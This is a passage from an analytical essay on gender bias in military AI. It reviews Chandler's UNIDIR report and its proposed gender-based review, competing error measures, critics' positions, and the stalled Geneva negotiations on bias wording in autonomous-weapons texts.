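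Women can also die because of a system that flags only men. According to the officers, the military usually attacked people on the list in their homes, often at night with their families present, and at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative. The military rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says it does not strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians. If the officers are right, many of the women who died were bystanders whom no system had flagged as fighters. A comparison of how often software flags men and women would not count those deaths.

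Another Israeli tool could affect estimates of how many bystanders are present. It tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza, and officers told journalists that the data influenced their choice of actions and weapons. Human Rights Watch warned that phone locations are imprecise and that many people could not charge their phones, so a block could look emptier than it was. Women and children would be at greater risk than men if fewer of them had their own phones, but Human Rights Watch gives no figures by sex.

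### Wider use and missing measurements

In October 2026 Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's Director, told journalists that armed forces were already using AI widely on the battlefield (Global Issues, *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). He said AI was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, and letting forces attack an unprecedented number of targets each day. His warning was about the loss of human judgement in general, but it bears on gender bias because a system with the same error rate will wrongly flag more civilians as it screens more people, and hurried reviewers are less likely to notice who they are.

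Chandler, SIPRI and Human Rights Watch give no measurement of a gender gap for any military system in use. The 10 percent error rate attributed to Lavender comes from anonymous sources and is not broken down by sex. To measure a gap, an investigator would need the system's output for everyone it had assessed, each person's sex, and independent evidence of who had been a fighter. An army could supply the first two from its own files, but the third is much harder to obtain, especially for people who died in a strike.

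## The recommendations and what states have done with them

Chandler makes two recommendations in the final chapter. The first is that states apply resolution 1325, the founding text of the Women, Peace and Security agenda, to their strategies for military AI. The second is that they develop specific ways to assess how each system represents and responds to gender, which Chandler calls a gender-based review.

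For the first recommendation, Chandler turns the themes of the agenda into questions. Does the strategy account for women's participation? Did the designers consider how to prevent conflict? Does the system protect human rights, and does it protect men, women, boys and girls equally? How would it serve relief and recovery after a war? A ministry could easily add these questions to a planning document. But Chandler sets no standard for a satisfactory answer, so an official could write that the designers had considered conflict prevention without having to change anything.

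Chandler acknowledges this danger, citing a study of AI principles in Ireland and the United Kingdom that found ethics guidelines served mainly to reassure investors and the public and to deflect regulation. Her second recommendation is more concrete.

### The gender-based review

The review begins with documentation, which Chandler models on *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru (who also co-wrote *Gender Shades*) and her colleagues. Each data set would come with a sheet stating its purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. A datasheet for drone footage from Afghanistan could record who labelled the people in it as fighters, and on what evidence, which would give an army some warning before it used the footage in another country. The sheet would not correct a wrong label, and its value depends on how candid its writer is.

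A *model card* does the same job for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards so that developers would report how well a model performs in different conditions and for different groups of people, including combinations such as older women. They made one for a program that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The card showed that the *false discovery rate*, meaning the share of "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Testing by sex alone would have obscured this by averaging older men with younger ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training on pictures of older men.

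Chandler wants similar tests of military models by gender, age and race, and by their intersections. Much then depends on which error the testers measure. In the invented town described earlier, two common measures give opposite impressions of the system:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags | 10% | about 1% |
| Share of flagged people who are civilians | 53% | 71% |

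The first measure is the risk that a civilian in the town will be flagged, which is much higher for men. The second, the false discovery rate, shows how far an officer can trust a name on the list. It is worse for women, because five of the seven women flagged were civilians. Both results are correct. Chandler quotes fairness researchers who say that choosing a test takes moral reasoning and knowledge of the field, but her review does not specify a measure, so an army could pick the one that makes its system look better.

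Small groups also make detection rates unreliable. The town has only ten female fighters, so one extra detection changes their detection rate by ten percentage points. If testers also divided the ten by age and ethnicity, they would have groups of two or three people, too small to give reliable rates. Useful tests of how gender, age and ethnicity combine need far more examples than most armed forces are likely to have.

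Chandler also asks for test scenarios that are distinct from the training data, and for independent testers to verify the results. The sharp drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet is a good reason for the first request. The review would cover every military use of AI, including personnel management and logistics, and Chandler considers it particularly important for systems meant to help people, such as those used in relief work. This breadth is sensible because the civilian evidence transfers best to recruitment.

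The review also covers data security. Records that an army gathers while delivering aid could help someone find and attack the people in them, so Chandler wants the data protected until the army disposes of the system. But the testers need records of people's gender, age and race to compare error rates across those groups, so the review itself creates some of the sensitive data it is supposed to protect.

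The review team would combine several disciplines, include specialists in gender studies, and take comments from the people who will use the system. Earlier in the report, Chandler also proposes that an international committee of experts evaluate some systems, particularly those that identify people, but this is not in the final list of recommendations. It would probably be the hardest proposal to carry out, because few governments would show foreign experts how their weapons choose targets.

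The executive summary calls for moratoriums or bans on military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harm, a stronger demand that is also missing from the list. In the final chapter, Chandler instead endorses limits that other bodies had proposed. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit systems that use sensors to target people. Chandler adds that a ban on autonomous weapons would not be enough, because military AI has many other uses. Read literally, the summary's demand could cover almost any system, whereas the listed measures are meant for armed forces that go on using AI.

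### Better recognition and better targeting

Chandler calls ethical approaches to targeting "at once important and contradictory". If the review works, a system will correctly recognise more kinds of people, including some who are targets.

If developers improved the system in the invented town until it detected female fighters as often as male ones, it would flag eight female fighters instead of two, so the army could find six more women whom it may lawfully attack. If the developers also reduced the share of civilian men wrongly flagged from 10 percent to 2 percent, 36 civilian men would come off the list. Both changes would improve how the system represents people, but the first would expose more women to attack, while the second would spare civilian men.

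The contradiction therefore looks weaker for civilians than Chandler suggests. If an army is going to use the system anyway, a civilian is safer when it classifies her correctly. But greater accuracy may also encourage the army to use the system more. A system that screens 1,000 civilians and wrongly flags 10 percent of them flags 100 people. If the error rate falls to 5 percent but the army screens 4,000, the system wrongly flags 200. Better recognition also requires more pictures and recordings of the population, which means more surveillance. Chandler warns that for many people, being included in such systems will mean being subject to technology designed to watch and control them, and she sees no straightforward technical fix.

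### Reduce the bias, ban the weapons, or leave gender out

Some governments and researchers want to reduce bias through testing and legal review. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police, held a roundtable on this approach on 9 March 2026 with Canada's UN mission and the Canadian Red Cross. DCAF's *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) summarises, without attribution, the views of 36 military lawyers, officials, researchers and others. The participants argued that gender analysis helps an army obey the law that already binds it. Social roles affect where men and women are at a given time, so a commander who ignores local patterns may misjudge how many civilians an attack would harm.

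*Does Military AI Have Gender?* proposes checking for bias in the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons, writing legal requirements into contracts with suppliers, and training commanders to question what the software recommends. It also suggests that the risk of bias might justify restricting the use of military AI in crowded cities and in wars against armed groups whose fighters are hard to identify. These measures have a practical advantage over a treaty on autonomous weapons because they also cover decision-support systems, which armed forces already use.

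Its main weakness is that, as the same report concedes, nobody has yet presented evidence that sufficient mitigation is possible. DCAF also says that armed forces lack adequate systems for assessing civilian harm and feeding the lessons back into AI development. Without such systems, an army may never learn whether a correction worked.

Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, would rather keep AI out of military systems altogether. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) argued that biased targeting could be deliberate, because an army could program a weapon to look for the markers of a particular group. Testing is a weak safeguard against this if the army that orders the tests also chose the markers. Acheson cites US "signature strikes" as a precedent, in which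 drones attacked people because of their observed behaviour, without substantial intelligence about who they were. AI could build such patterns of behaviour into the weapon's code.

This is a serious objection to relying on audits alone. Acheson's further claim that the benefits of military AI are so far only assertions is too sweeping. The DCAF participants cited DELTA, a Ukrainian system that collects information on civilian movements and counts adults and children separately, which helps planners send aid that suits children's needs. That is a benefit, though it is unrelated to choosing targets. Acheson also repeats the claim about women's voices that later tests did not support.

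Supporters of prohibition and supporters of mitigation also disagree over whether states should have a duty to prevent bias or only to mitigate it. In the GGE in May 2023, Mexico asked for measures that would prevent bias in autonomous weapons, while others were content to mitigate it. The DCAF participants accepted that nobody can eliminate bias entirely. If they are right, a strict duty to prevent it would amount to a ban on AI that selects people as targets, while a duty to mitigate it would allow almost any system whose makers had tried to do so.

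Some of the roundtable's participants feared that their own approach, which applied the Women, Peace and Security agenda to autonomous weapons, could make those weapons seem legitimate. That would conflict with the agenda's commitment to disarmament.

A sceptic can accept that bias matters and still see no need for a weapons text to mention gender. The states that opposed the wording in 2021 asked for more research, and their best argument is that no public study has measured a gender gap in a military system. The law protects civilians of either sex, so a general duty to test for bias ought to catch gender bias too. A list of groups could also lead armies to pay less attention to any group the drafters forgot, and Chandler's own neglect of children and people with disabilities shows how easily drafters can forget one.

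The weakness of this position is that an army can choose which groups to compare if its duty doesn't name any. Testers find gaps only between the groups they compare, as *Gender Shades* showed.

The usual compromise is the phrase "unintended bias". The adjective is there because every targeting system favours some features on purpose, such as the outline of a tank. But the phrase leaves out the deliberate bias that Acheson fears, and it is unclear whether it covers bias that an army has discovered and decided to tolerate. Participants at the DCAF roundtable asked whether armed forces were implicitly accepting higher error rates for women, minorities and people with darker skin. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which drew on transcripts of the 2024 GGE sessions, identified bias as one of the subjects on which the talks had deadlocked.

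Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. Rebalancing a data set does not remove the assumptions of the people who build and use the system, and the system's use can affect later training data. If a system flags mostly men, soldiers will investigate mostly men and record more male suspects, and a model trained on those records will be more strongly biased towards flagging men. Bode also points out that systems that researchers later found to be biased had worked acceptably in their makers' tests.

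Bode concludes that technical solutions will not be enough and that the professions that build AI must change whom they employ and how they think. The diagnosis is convincing and supports Chandler's demand that a review look at the whole life of a system. The remedy is less certain. A more mixed team might notice an omission sooner, but Bode cites no evidence that such teams build less biased weapons, and changing a professional culture may take decades.

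### The talks in Geneva

The dispute over wording began before Chandler's report. In 2019, a draft of the GGE's report included a paragraph warning that autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state objected during the discussion, but the paragraph was missing from the version delegates received later that day. South Africa and Canada questioned the removal, without effect.

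In September 2021 delegates considered a draft that named "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a key consideration. According to the Global Observatory, a number of states and civil society groups welcomed the phrase and others opposed it. Chandler's report came out that December, too late for this round of talks but in time for the next. UNIDIR records that gender bias stayed on the agenda in 2022 and 2023 but was still missing from the final documents of both years. In 2023 the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias, and Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. That year's final report encouraged states to reduce "unintended bias" but did not mention any of these characteristics.

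Supporters tried again in March 2024 with a working paper called *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*. Bode called the discussion around it the GGE's most substantive so far on the subject. Accounts differ on who submitted it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Bode named the same six a week after the session, and Geneva Internet Platform's *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024) lists their missions as UNIDIR's partners in a side event on gender. But Cho's *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a UNIDIR presentation from that August, credits the paper to ten states without naming them. Six is the better-supported number, although other states may have added their names later.

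Some progress on bias in general followed the paper. From 2024 the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of talks. *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) found that the September 2024 version referred to unwanted bias in data sets and to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and objected that these two categories did not cover the whole problem. Under the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias, including bias in data sets". This includes Mexico's verb, but immediately qualifies it with "as much as possible". The text mentions neither gender nor race. Such drafts do not record who resisted a phrase, so the omission cannot fairly be blamed on any particular state.

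The sentence is also legally weak. It belongs to a list of things that states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations, while other parts of the draft say "must" or "prohibited". In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete the wording that separates these measures from legal obligations, because the campaign wanted the whole text to become a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate, by contrast, said when the group presented its final report that the group's work should not form the basis of a legally binding instrument.

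The decision passed to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Ireland, Mexico and Panama had also sponsored the 2024 paper on bias. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Supporters of a reference to gender therefore have two more years to argue for one, but any state can still refuse it.

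### National policy and the report's influence

Armed forces had accepted the general aim of reducing bias before Chandler wrote. The US Defense Department promised in its ethical principles of February 2020 to minimise unintended bias in AI, and a US-led political declaration of 2023 calls on other states to do the same. Bode notes that many newer lists of principles for military AI also mention bias. Such a promise can lead to good testing, but it does not require anyone to compare results for men and women.

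The Women, Peace and Security agenda, on which Chandler's first recommendation depends, has meanwhile lost support in the United States, the largest military power. In April 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he had ended the department's programme on it and would do only the minimum the law requires. Support has weakened elsewhere too. One participant in the DCAF roundtable said the subject was not popular in the military at the moment, and others spoke of a global backlash against feminism.

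No state appears to run the kind of gender-based review Chandler proposed, at least in public. Officials or officers from Canada, Australia, Japan, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and several other European countries attended the DCAF roundtable, but its report describes no such review. According to the report, states still lack standard definitions of bias and standard questions to put to suppliers. An army could be running a review in secret, but that would not give outsiders the transparency Chandler wanted.

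Her proposal has reappeared mainly in UNIDIR's own work. The institute's 2024 factsheet recommends that states conduct gender reviews of new weapons as part of their regular legal reviews, which is more practical than creating a separate procedure. Shimona Mohan, who co-wrote the factsheet, and Renata Dalaqua, who now heads UNIDIR's gender and disarmament work, both commented on Chandler's report before publication and attended the DCAF roundtable. This overlap shows that a small group of specialists has kept working on the idea, but it is weak evidence that governments have taken it up.

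The general language on bias in the GGE's draft is not good evidence of Chandler's influence either, because delegates had been discussing bias since 2019 and the draft omits the word she most wanted included. The closest thing to evidence of an effect on policy is a remark by an unnamed roundtable participant, who said such discussions guided their side's policy development, including on standards for industry.
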